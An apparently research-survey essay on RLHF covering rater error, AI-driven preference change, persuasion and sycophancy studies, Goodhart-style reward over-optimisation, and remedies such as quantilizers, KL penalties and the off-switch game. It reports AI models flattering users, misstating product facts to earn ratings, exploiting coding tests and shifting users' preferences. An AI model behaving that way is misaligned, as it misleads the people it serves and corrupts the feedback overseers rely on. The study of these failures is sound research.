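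Researchers also noticed length bias early, and Singhal and colleagues had studied it in RLHF by 2024. Wu's reward models gave slightly higher scores to longer responses even with the original labels, with a correlation of 0.16. Longer answers may be more useful, so this correlation alone is not evidence of rater error. But it rose to 0.29 when Wu reversed 30% of the labels at random. Random reversals can't make long answers better, so the models must have been relying more on length as other evidence got weaker.

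### Why crude assumptions worked

In 2015 Christiano identified the model of human error as the central difficulty, and in 2017 Steinhardt and Evans showed how a learner could mistake a systematic error for a preference. Reward models make this mistake when they favour agreement with false beliefs. The prediction is borne out because it preceded the evidence and named the mechanism through which the failure arose. However, none of these writers predicted sycophancy in particular, and they had little visible effect on practice, where a formula from 1952 is still the standard way to interpret ratings.

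RLHF produced assistants that people wanted to use, though someone who had read only Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem might have expected a system with such a crude view of people to be useless or worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to a learner that assumes nothing about human rationality. RLHF assumes that people tend to choose the better answer, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann asked for. It is roughly true for most of what people ask an assistant. Even on Shapira's questions, which were built around users' mistakes, the reward models usually favoured correction.

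Asking people to compare finished answers also avoids many of the errors that cause problems for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An IRL learner that watches someone procrastinate has to work out why she keeps waiting, but her procrastination hardly matters if someone simply asks her whether she would rather finish early or late. It also doesn't matter whether a rater forgets passwords or walks to closed cafés. Raters can still misjudge the answers themselves, for example by preferring the one that sounds supportive.

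Christiano's argument suggests a further reason. He wrote that a perfectly accurate model of people only lets a machine imitate them, and that the machine needs a theory of their mistakes only if it is to do better than they do. Much of an assistant's usefulness comes from imitation, which it learned from human text before raters saw any of its answers. RLHF then chooses among answers that the earlier model might plausibly have given, and the penalty keeps the assistant close to that model, so a slightly wrong reward can do only limited damage. When developers wanted models to outperform people at mathematics and programming, they increasingly used rewards based on checks a program can run, which don't require anyone to infer a goal from fallible choices.

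### When the worst case would matter

These protections are weakest when most raters make the same mistake, nobody discovers it later, and the system can find answers far from anything a person would have written. Advice on a city's transport network could meet all three conditions. Raters would judge the plan by how sensible it sounded, they might share misconceptions about traffic, and the results could take twenty years to appear. Raters would disagree too little to expose the error, and strong optimisation would then make a common misconception nearly universal. This falls far short of the theorem's worst case, in which the learner could be wrong about everything a person wants, but for transport advice it would be nearly as bad.

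Researchers could study the danger by having raters compare answers to questions where the intuitive answer is wrong. The researchers would know the correct answers but keep them from the raters, and would train reward models on larger and larger sets of comparisons. More comparisons should make the reward models more accurate if the raters' errors are mostly random, but more confident in the wrong answers if the errors are systematic.

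The researchers could then use the correct answers in some subjects to teach the reward model how raters go wrong there, and test it in others, much as Shah and colleagues used grids with known rewards. If a correction learned from medical questions also worked for economics, developers could measure human error in a few areas and allow for it elsewhere. But if every subject needed its own correction, they could not make one for questions whose answers nobody can check.

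## Do people's preferences change under the system's influence?

Allowing for raters' mistakes makes sense only if they have settled preferences to be mistaken about. Most of the theory so far assumes that they do, and deals with how a system might misread or distort the evidence of those preferences. In Taylor's example, someone who has just had heroin may say they like it when they don't. But someone who takes it for a month may really come to want it, and then their report is accurate. An assistant could likewise cause a user to misreport their preferences, or it could change them. A perfect lie detector would catch the false report, but it wouldn't detect the change in preferences because the user would be telling the truth.

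### Are there values to discover?

Commenters on Armstrong's *Uninfluenceable learning agents* disagreed about whether people's long-range values exist before people reflect on them. One commenter, who thought that only narrow values exist before reflection, pointed out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes that values cause behaviour. In this commenter's view, the way a person's brain works causes their current behaviour and would also produce coherent long-range values if they reflected for long enough. Those values would form only after that reflection, so they can't have caused any behaviour that a learner has observed.

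The other participant, who thought the values were already implicit in the brain, accepted that several interpretations of a brain might be possible, but argued that some are more natural than others and that a preference for simple explanations should pick out the right one. This participant also asked why, if values appear only after long reflection, anyone should care what the reflection concludes unless they already value it. The first participant answered that caring about the process is itself a narrow value, which is a reasonable reply. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem makes it harder to rely on simplicity to find the right interpretation.

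If the first participant is right, Christiano's case for well-designed learners has a gap, because it requires values that were settled before the learner first acted. People may instead reflect with the system's help, in which case the facts it mentions and the order of its arguments partly determine what they end up valuing. The learner could interpret every statement correctly and still be learning values it had helped to create. Armstrong noted in the same discussion that narrow preferences would turn out the same in many alternative histories, while ambitious ones depend much more on the details.

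The dispute hardly matters for most requests people make of an assistant. Someone who asks for a flight to Lisbon already wanted one before opening the app. The dispute matters more when people ask whether to leave a job or forgive a friend, because they may still be working out what they want.

### A model in which preferences move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped the assumption that preferences are fixed. Russell and Dragan were among the authors. In the CIRL game, θ stood for what the human values and never changed. Here it stands for the person's cognitive state, which includes their beliefs and emotions as well as their preferences, and the system's action a can change it along with the state of the world s:

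T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

The reward R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) depends on the person's cognitive state θ, so the same person may judge the same event differently at different times. The system influences someone if their cognitive state develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing.

In the main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, or do nothing. Bob as he is now rates being shown them at −100. Once they have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he rates them at +100 and wants more. No policy is best by both standards, so the designer has to choose whose judgement counts. Three obvious choices are Bob at each moment, Bob at the end, and Bob at the start:

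Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), Σ R_{θ_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), Σ R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

With the first sum, the AI loses 100 by converting Bob and gains 100 at every later step. After three steps it is 100 ahead, so it converts him. The second sum rises as soon as the AI converts him, because the converted Bob judges the conversion. The third protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them, the AI will keep him that way, and will draw him back in if he loses interest.

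If outcomes are judged by a person's starting preferences, the system can also change that person in a direction they will hate. Carroll and colleagues, who compared eight objectives, adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be miserable as one. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there.

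| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changing people pays if they are easier to please afterwards |
| The person at the end | Anything is allowed if the final person approves |
| The person at the start | Early views become permanent, or pursuing them changes the person anyway |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help them develop any further, and may still influence them |
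| The person at each moment, with a ban on influencing them | In most of the examples, the best policy is to do nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Some influence pays immediately, and the system is less capable |
| One set of preferences that the designer considers correct | The designer has to justify the choice, and pursuing those preferences may still change them |
| Every possible version of the person, all of whom must prefer the result to having no system | Doing nothing may be the only policy that passes |

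The fourth objective resembles Armstrong and colleagues' remedy, a harmless default policy. It gives the learner a fixed target even if values form through reflection. But a tutor or therapist is supposed to help people develop in ways they wouldn't have on their own.

This comparison of eight objectives doesn't prove that every possible objective fails, and Carroll and colleagues say only that there may be no straightforward solution. They also point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences. The mathematics can't be used to distinguish good influence from bad, either. If the AI introduced Bob to difficult music that he disliked at first and later loved, many people would call it education, but the numbers could be exactly the same.

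### The precedent of recommender systems

Recommender systems, which choose the next video or post for a user, raised this problem before chatbots did. Developers who train these systems by reinforcement learning usually reward engagement, such as clicks. Each click reflects the user's tastes at that moment, so the system is in effect maximising the first of the three sums. Carroll and colleagues cite Russell's 2019 argument that a system trained to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

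One suggested remedy was to make such systems short-sighted, so that they couldn't gain from a slow change in someone's tastes. Carroll and colleagues proved a result that partly supports this. If a system can make one irreversible change to a person, and the average reward available afterwards is higher than the best average available without the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make it. But a short-sighted system has no reason to avoid clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. This problem was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer planning horizons.

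The research on recommender systems is a precedent for the incentive to change people's preferences, but it is much weaker evidence that this incentive has changed anyone's preferences. Clicks may rise because a system has found what someone already liked or because it has changed what they like, and we can't tell which from clicks alone.

How the incentive carries over to RLHF is also unclear. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual method for language models with judging by the preferences a person ends up with, because raters compare answers after reading them. They also list it as an example of ignoring later effects. Both descriptions fit, because an answer can earn a better rating by swaying the rater while they read it but earns nothing extra for changing them permanently, since someone else will probably rate the next one.

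### How far AI can move people's opinions

Persuasion experiments show how far AI can shift people's opinions when it is instructed to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several groups of human persuaders in chats about British policy. One group was 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and could win up to £1,000. The models moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters. When the researchers limited a model to human typing speeds and message lengths, it only tied with debaters who had since had extra coaching.

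The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that the models changed what people believed about a policy more than what they wanted from it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, people who had talked to a model gave about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, neither the models nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

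Studies with shorter follow-ups found that more of the effect remained. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o persisted after a month. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but found no evidence that conversations could make people more confident.

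Even a 1.9-point shift from one short chat would matter if the effect grew with daily use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to this with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

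Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate. That seems right for politics, which may seldom come up when people use a chatbot for other things. Their conclusion is less reassuring about subjects that users raise every day, such as their health or marriage.

Other writers have noticed the same gap between the laboratory and ordinary life. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no real-world evidence of AI's persuasive power. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) thinks this power probably doesn't carry over to ordinary life, but counts shaping people's preferences as persuasion and stresses how poorly anyone understands AI's abilities in this area. So the absence of visible effects is weak evidence that AI isn't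 changing people's preferences.

Developers don't normally instruct assistants to change users' minds, so it also matters what a model does without such instructions. The evidence is mixed. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models had a clear effect when told to argue for a side and no detectable effect otherwise. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that a model with no instruction to push people either way moved opinion by 0.37 on a scale from −5 to 5, compared with 0.96 for the most effective persuader in the study.

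### Influence that earns a better rating

Persuasion matters for RLHF when the people whose minds have changed also give higher ratings. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested something like Bob's example on 3,996 Americans. Each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could shift belief substantially in both directions. People who had heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who had heard the case against. Unlike in Bob's example, later corrections reversed the effect.

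Advice about personal conflicts comes closer to changing what people want. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then asked 800 people to discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either took their side or criticised them. Those whose model took their side felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly, trusted the model more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it.

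Telling people whether advice came from a person or an AI did not significantly change how it affected their judgement. Participants often described the flattering models as objective or fair, even when the models had only echoed their own views.

The study by Cheng and colleagues has two limitations. It had no neutral condition, so the criticism may have produced part of the difference by making people more willing to apologise. It also measured intentions straight after the conversation, and someone who felt vindicated then might still have apologised a few days later. But the study shows that an answer can make someone less inclined to make peace and also earn a higher rating, and training on user feedback would reinforce such answers.

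People may be easiest to influence when they are still forming a view, as the first participant in the dispute about values would expect. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend a policy. At several points two approaches were defensible, and the agent favoured one chosen by coin toss. On the analytical decisions, the specialists chose the approach the agent favoured 86% of the time. Afterwards more than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices.

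These were professional judgements about data, and some specialists may have gone along without being convinced. Still, the specialists followed a random lean far more readily than people in the political studies gave up existing opinions. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but if the pattern is real, studies of established political opinions will underestimate how much an assistant can influence someone who hasn't decided yet.

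### Feedback with hindsight

One proposed remedy is to ask people for ratings later, when they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask a chatbot which products meet it. The customer scores 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying something unsuitable, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, with a higher score the closer the price is to that of the cheapest suitable option.

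The researchers trained one model on ratings given at the end of the chat and another on ratings given after the customer had learned more about the purchase. During training, a language model played both the customer and the rater. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the true value of customers' decisions fell below zero. In one example, the model trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the model trained on later ratings correctly said that none of the televisions did.

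Liang and colleagues then tried both kinds of model on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after the chat, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people could barely tell the two apart. Asking people for their judgment after they have seen the outcome is therefore a promising way to correct distorted reports, at least in cases like buying a television, where buyers soon find out whether they got what they wanted.

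Collecting ratings with hindsight does not address changed preferences, and it could make that problem worse. Liang and colleagues gave each participant a requirement, such as 8K resolution, that the chatbot could not change. Their mathematical analysis also assumes that the user's preferences are fixed. Carroll and colleagues describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant learns that she gives better ratings if it soothes her worries about her health. Eventually she stops worrying, eats badly and is truly satisfied. If Alice then rated the assistant with hindsight, she would give it an excellent rating based on her changed preferences.

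### What remains untested

None of the experiments on real people trained a model to change what people want. For ordinary training to produce such a model, people would have to give higher ratings because they had changed, and training would have to reinforce the earlier answers that changed them. Cheng and Costello found signs of such higher ratings within a single conversation. Reinforcing the earlier answers requires a system that learns from the same users over time, for example from their later ratings or from whether they return. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a model learned to talk users into things they then enjoyed, but the researchers had set up the simulated users to enjoy them.

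Russell's prediction that such systems will make people's preferences easier to satisfy is therefore untested for RLHF. AI can change opinions and sometimes behaviour, as *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found. But this shows only that AI can have such effects, and the studies that followed people for longest found that most of the change faded. Treating values as fixed, as some theorists did, was a workable approximation for everyday errands but a doubtful one for advice.

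A company with a widely used assistant could settle much of this in about eighteen months. It would randomly assign consenting new users to two versions that differed only in whether training had used returning users' ratings. A third group would go without the assistant, to show how people's preferences develop on their own. At the start, researchers would measure what people in all three groups wanted by recording choices with real consequences, such as how they spent money or time, and would ask which changes in themselves they would welcome. They would repeat these measurements over a year, then give both groups of users the same assistant for six months and measure once more.

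Everyone would also rate the same fixed set of answers at the start and end of the year. If users of the version trained on returning users' ratings came to like that version's typical answers more than they had at first, and the other groups did not, the system would have changed its users' preferences. If their ratings of the fixed set stayed the same while their satisfaction with their own assistant rose, the assistant would have become better at satisfying the preferences they already had.

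## Over-optimisation of a learned reward and the remedies theorists proposed

Even if people's preferences never changed and raters always reported them correctly, a reward model would still be an approximation learned from a limited set of comparisons. Early theorists predicted that a reward that is nearly right on familiar cases can fail badly once a system maximises it. Suppose a reward model is meant to score answers from 0 to 10. It scores 999 in every thousand correctly but mistakenly gives the other one 20. Someone who checked a few dozen answers at random would probably think the model was excellent, but a system searching for the highest score would pick the wrongly scored answer whenever it found it.

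Russell had published a version of this warning by 2016, as had Amodei and colleagues, and the Atari agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained against a frozen reward model soon ran into the problem. Other theorists tried to work out when it would happen and how to prevent it. Their remedies need a separate assessment, because predicting a problem correctly doesn't guarantee that the proposed remedy will work.

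### Rewards that are wrong in a few places

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, modelled an agent whose reward signal is wrong in some situations. Each state s has a true reward, and a corruption function C_s turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" (2017) uses a function to describe how the reward an agent observes can differ from the true reward. In most states the two are the same. In one of the paper's examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. In a real case from 2016, an agent playing a boat-racing game circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and lost every race.

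If the reward in any state might be corrupt in any way, no agent can be sure of doing well. A robot rewarded for both showering and baking cakes can't tell which reward is false. Everitt and colleagues then made the problem much easier by assuming that only a few states could be corrupt, that most states offered a decent reward, and that the agent could go to any state and stay there.

An ordinary reinforcement learner could still do almost as badly as possible, because it seeks the highest observed reward. An agent that treats the reward only as evidence of what people want, as a CIRL agent treats human behaviour, could do as badly. After exploring, it still settles on the state that looks best to it, and if it cannot learn which states are corrupt, that state may be one of them.

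Cross-checking solved the problem in Everitt and colleagues' model. A robot that can learn the value of showering only while in the shower has no way to check what it learns. If it can also learn that value from other places, and at most two of those places give false reports, then a majority of five reports must be right. Everitt and colleagues thought that careful human evaluations or a large collection of stories could provide such reports, and that CIRL was a borderline case.

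RLHF has some of this protection because several raters can judge the same answer without being in the agent's situation. But the vote works only if most reports are correct, so it doesn't remove a bias that most raters share.

### Four ways a measure can fail

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people put pressure on it for purposes of control. This became known as Goodhart's law, but it doesn't explain why the collapse happens. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separated four mechanisms behind it. The table's basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), which used the same four categories. The two examples about long answers come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

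| Mechanism | Small example | What it could look like in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional: choosing high scores also selects for errors in the score | A coach picks players by height alone | The top-scoring answer is good, but less good than its score |
| Extremal: a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down at the extremes | A gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its makers designed it for | Longer answers are better up to a point, but the reward model favours length beyond it |
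| Causal: someone changes the measure without changing what it is supposed to track | A teacher raises students' grades without teaching them more | Informative answers tend to be long, so the policy adds words without information |
| Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the measure | People supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones | A model works out how to deceive its reward model |

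Only some of these make things worse as optimisation continues. Suppose a score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, and quality and noise have equal variance. Quality then rises by an average of one point for every two points of score, which is disappointing but means that more optimisation still helps.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguished a weak form of the law, in which over-optimising is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. The paper proved that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur.

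### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured the effect for language models. Collecting enough human judgements to trace a whole curve would have been very expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

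They tried two methods. Best-of-n has the model write n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other method was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. For both, they measured how far the resulting policy had moved from the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. Two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

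Here α describes how much the first steps of optimisation help, and β describes how quickly the benefit disappears. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps rising. Answers with higher proxy scores are usually better at first, but past the peak the search increasingly finds answers whose proxy scores are too high.

The formulas also show how far optimisation can go past the peak before the whole gain is lost. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Beyond those points, the formulas predict worse answers than the original model's.

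For best-of-n, the KL divergence equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. Choosing the best of 100 answers therefore gives a divergence of about 3.6 and a d of about 1.9. Gao and colleagues settled on their best-of-n formula after trying values of n up to 1,000, where the divergence is about 6. The formula still fitted when they tested it up to 60,000, where the divergence is about 10.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller policy's. This conflicts with the expectation that more capable agents exploit their rewards more, though the researchers compared only two policy sizes.

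They attributed most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation had moved the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. This is plausible, but they did not test each mechanism separately. Regressional error with normal noise could not have produced the decline, and they thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart.

*Embedded Agency* had said that extremal failures may occur with little or no warning. In these experiments, however, the gold score fell smoothly enough for researchers to extrapolate it. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the pattern might not hold once models can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

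Their design also left out errors in human judgement, because the gold model was right by definition. Real raters make such errors, as they did when OpenAI's simulated robot hand fooled them. The measurements therefore cover the gap between a reward model and its labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want.

Answer quality can still rise and then fall with further optimisation when there is no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing this pattern in reinforcement learning also fitted methods such as direct preference optimisation, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse.

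Optimising an imperfect reward need not make quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample can't make the results systematically worse. The paper also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which, depending on the conditions, quality can improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward's errors favour the answers that optimisation is likely to find.

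### Newer rewards, including tests run by programs

By 2026 many developers were training on rewards other than a single score learned from human comparisons. One approach has a language model check each answer against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the checker and a separate reference panel to assess its decisions. The checker's reward rose sharply in both medicine and science, while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. Of the criteria that the checker newly credited during training, the share credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Stronger checkers reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

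Quality can also start to fall very early. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, a model's accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of training, while its reward rose. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, but teams calculate KL divergence in different ways, and if this figure was an average per word, the divergence for a whole answer would have been much larger. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

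Rewards computed by a program avoid the biases of human raters, but the program can be wrong too. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 examples from a coding model's training data. In 19.4% of them, the code passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix in a case described in the bug report. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a finding by Zhong and colleagues that coding agents often exploit the tests when their task is impossible.

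Researchers disagree about how accurate such checks need to be. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) cites one group that thinks noisy checks may be tolerable and another that found systematic errors had effects that the error rate doesn't predict. Both could be right, because the effect depends on the kind of error. A test that randomly rejects one correct program in ten slows learning, but one that accepts any program that prints the expected output teaches the model to print that output without solving the task.

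To study this directly, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* started with an exact checker and damaged it in seven ways, one stage at a time. Researchers could then compare the trained reward with the true one for every answer, which is rarely possible. The experiments used only one kind of task and models with 4 billion parameters, so they can't settle the dispute for larger systems.

### Quantilizers

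If maximising an imperfect reward is dangerous, a system could aim for good options instead of the best one. Jessica Taylor formalised this idea as the quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) illustrated the need for it with an AI that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer begins with a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the actions a human trader would be likely to take. It ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. If D(a) is the original probability of action a, its new probability Q(a) can't exceed D(a)/q. For any harm c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

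Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it was before. If human traders would cause a crash once in ten million decisions, a quantilizer that picks from their top 1% would cause one at most once in 100,000. This holds even if the reward doesn't depend on crashes at all. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same limit on harm achieves a higher expected reward.

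Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to handle corrupt rewards. Their agent visits every state, then picks at random among those whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and the other conditions of their easier problem hold, the agent loses no more than about 6% of the maximum reward. They also thought the method would suit the boat race, where circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning. An agent that accepted a slightly lower score could choose from many winning routes.

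"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" tested quantilizers, which choose at random among the options whose observed reward meets a threshold. The test used a small grid where one tile seemed to be worth 1 but was really worth nothing. An ordinary reinforcement learner spent nearly all its time on that tile and earned about 0.01 per step. Random choice helps when good options outnumber corrupt ones, and quantilizers averaged between 0.67 and 0.77 per step, depending on the threshold, when the grid had four good tiles. With only one good tile, they averaged between 0.05 and 0.38.

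Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three harder tasks, with human demonstrations as the trusted distribution. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and the agent that maximised this reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers beat the maximising agent on all three tasks. One clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations on the hopping task, but on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too strong.

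Carey also showed that the guarantee holds if the reward overlooks only harms, but not if it can also overlook benefits of any size. The trusted actions might then look safe on average only because large hidden benefits cancel out large hidden harms, and a quantilizer could discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. When the reward can overlook such benefits, only imitation has a guarantee.

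Taylor recognised that repeated decisions also weaken the guarantee. If a system picks from the top 1% at each of three steps, a harmful plan that needs an unusual choice at every step can become up to a million times more likely. This matters for AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps on one task. The guarantee also assumes that harm is rare in the trusted distribution, which may not be true of a model that has learned from the whole internet.

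### Best-of-n and the KL penalty compared

Best-of-n is the closest thing to a quantilizer in common use. It can only choose an answer that appears among its n samples, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as before. The best of 100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantilizer that picks from the top 1%. It stays slightly closer to the original model, with a KL divergence of 3.6 against 4.6 for the quantilizer.

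Gao's results show why such a limit is not enough. It keeps rare disasters fairly rare, but it doesn't stop common faults from becoming the usual output. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, choosing the best of 100 answers raises that rate to at most once in 10,000. But suppose 2% of its answers are misleading and the reward model scores all of those above the rest. At least one will appear among 100 samples with probability 1 − 0.98^100, so the system will pick a misleading answer about 87% of the time.

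The KL penalty, which RLHF uses to discourage moving away from the original model, lacks even this protection against rare disasters. It restricts the average change in log-probability, so a policy can make a rare answer much more likely while incurring only a small penalty. Suppose a particular failure occurs once in a million answers and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000 points. Raising its frequency to 1% multiplies its probability by 10,000 and adds about 10 points to the average score. The resulting KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than half that of choosing the better of two answers. Developers can clip extreme scores, which would deal with this example but not with every large error. *Whether or Where?* (2026), a study of best-of-n, cites *Catastrophic Goodhart*, whose subtitle makes the same point about very large reward errors.

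In Gao's experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from the original model. It made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalty is a convenient way to limit how far the policy moves from the original model, but it doesn't make the reward model harder to exploit.

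For a given KL divergence, best-of-n also gets nearly as much reward as any method can, according to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026). Its drawback is that the system has to write n answers for each question. Reinforcement learning does most of its computation during training, which helps explain why developers accept its weaker guarantees.

One participant in a comment thread on Forethought's newsletter said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Sampling from one is easier, because a system can generate many answers and pick at random from the top few. A useful experiment would compare this sampling method with KL-penalised training at the same average reward. Researchers could plant a rare, harmful answer that the reward model overrates and count how often each method produces it.

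### Uncertainty about the reward

Other theorists wanted to design machines that allow for errors in their reward. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), brought together several versions of this idea, including two from 2017.

In the off-switch game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose it assigns a 60% chance to an action being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance to it being worth −10. Acting is then worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and stops the robot when the action is bad, letting them decide is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, so this is the robot's best option.

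That gain comes from the robot's uncertainty. If the robot were sure the action was worth +10, it would gain nothing by asking. The gain also depends on the person's judgement. In this example, if the person makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, deferring is worth only 2, the same as acting without permission.

In inverse reward design, the machine is uncertain whether the reward a designer wrote down is the true one. It assumes that the designer chose this reward because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. Suppose the designer of a delivery robot thought only about pavements and grass. The written reward might treat ice like pavement, but the robot can infer little about ice from this, because the designer never considered it. Many possible true rewards fit the evidence, and under some of them crossing the ice is a disaster. A cautious robot would go round, but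 one that averaged over the possibilities might still cross, so uncertainty protects people only if the machine is also cautious or can ask.

Reward-model ensembles are a modest version of this approach. Developers train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the score is unreliable. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) cites studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues of ensembles as a defence against over-optimisation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* credits earlier work with showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking.

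*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) makes the caution explicit for best-of-n by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

cautious score = estimated reward − λ · uncertainty

For instance, three reward models might give one answer scores of 7, 7 and 7, and another 12, 6 and 3. Both average 7. If λ is 1, subtracting the standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty lowers the second answer's score to about 3.3, so the system chooses the first. The method fails when all the models make the same mistake. Three models trained on the same raters' judgments may all overrate a confident answer, and their agreement will make the score look reliable.

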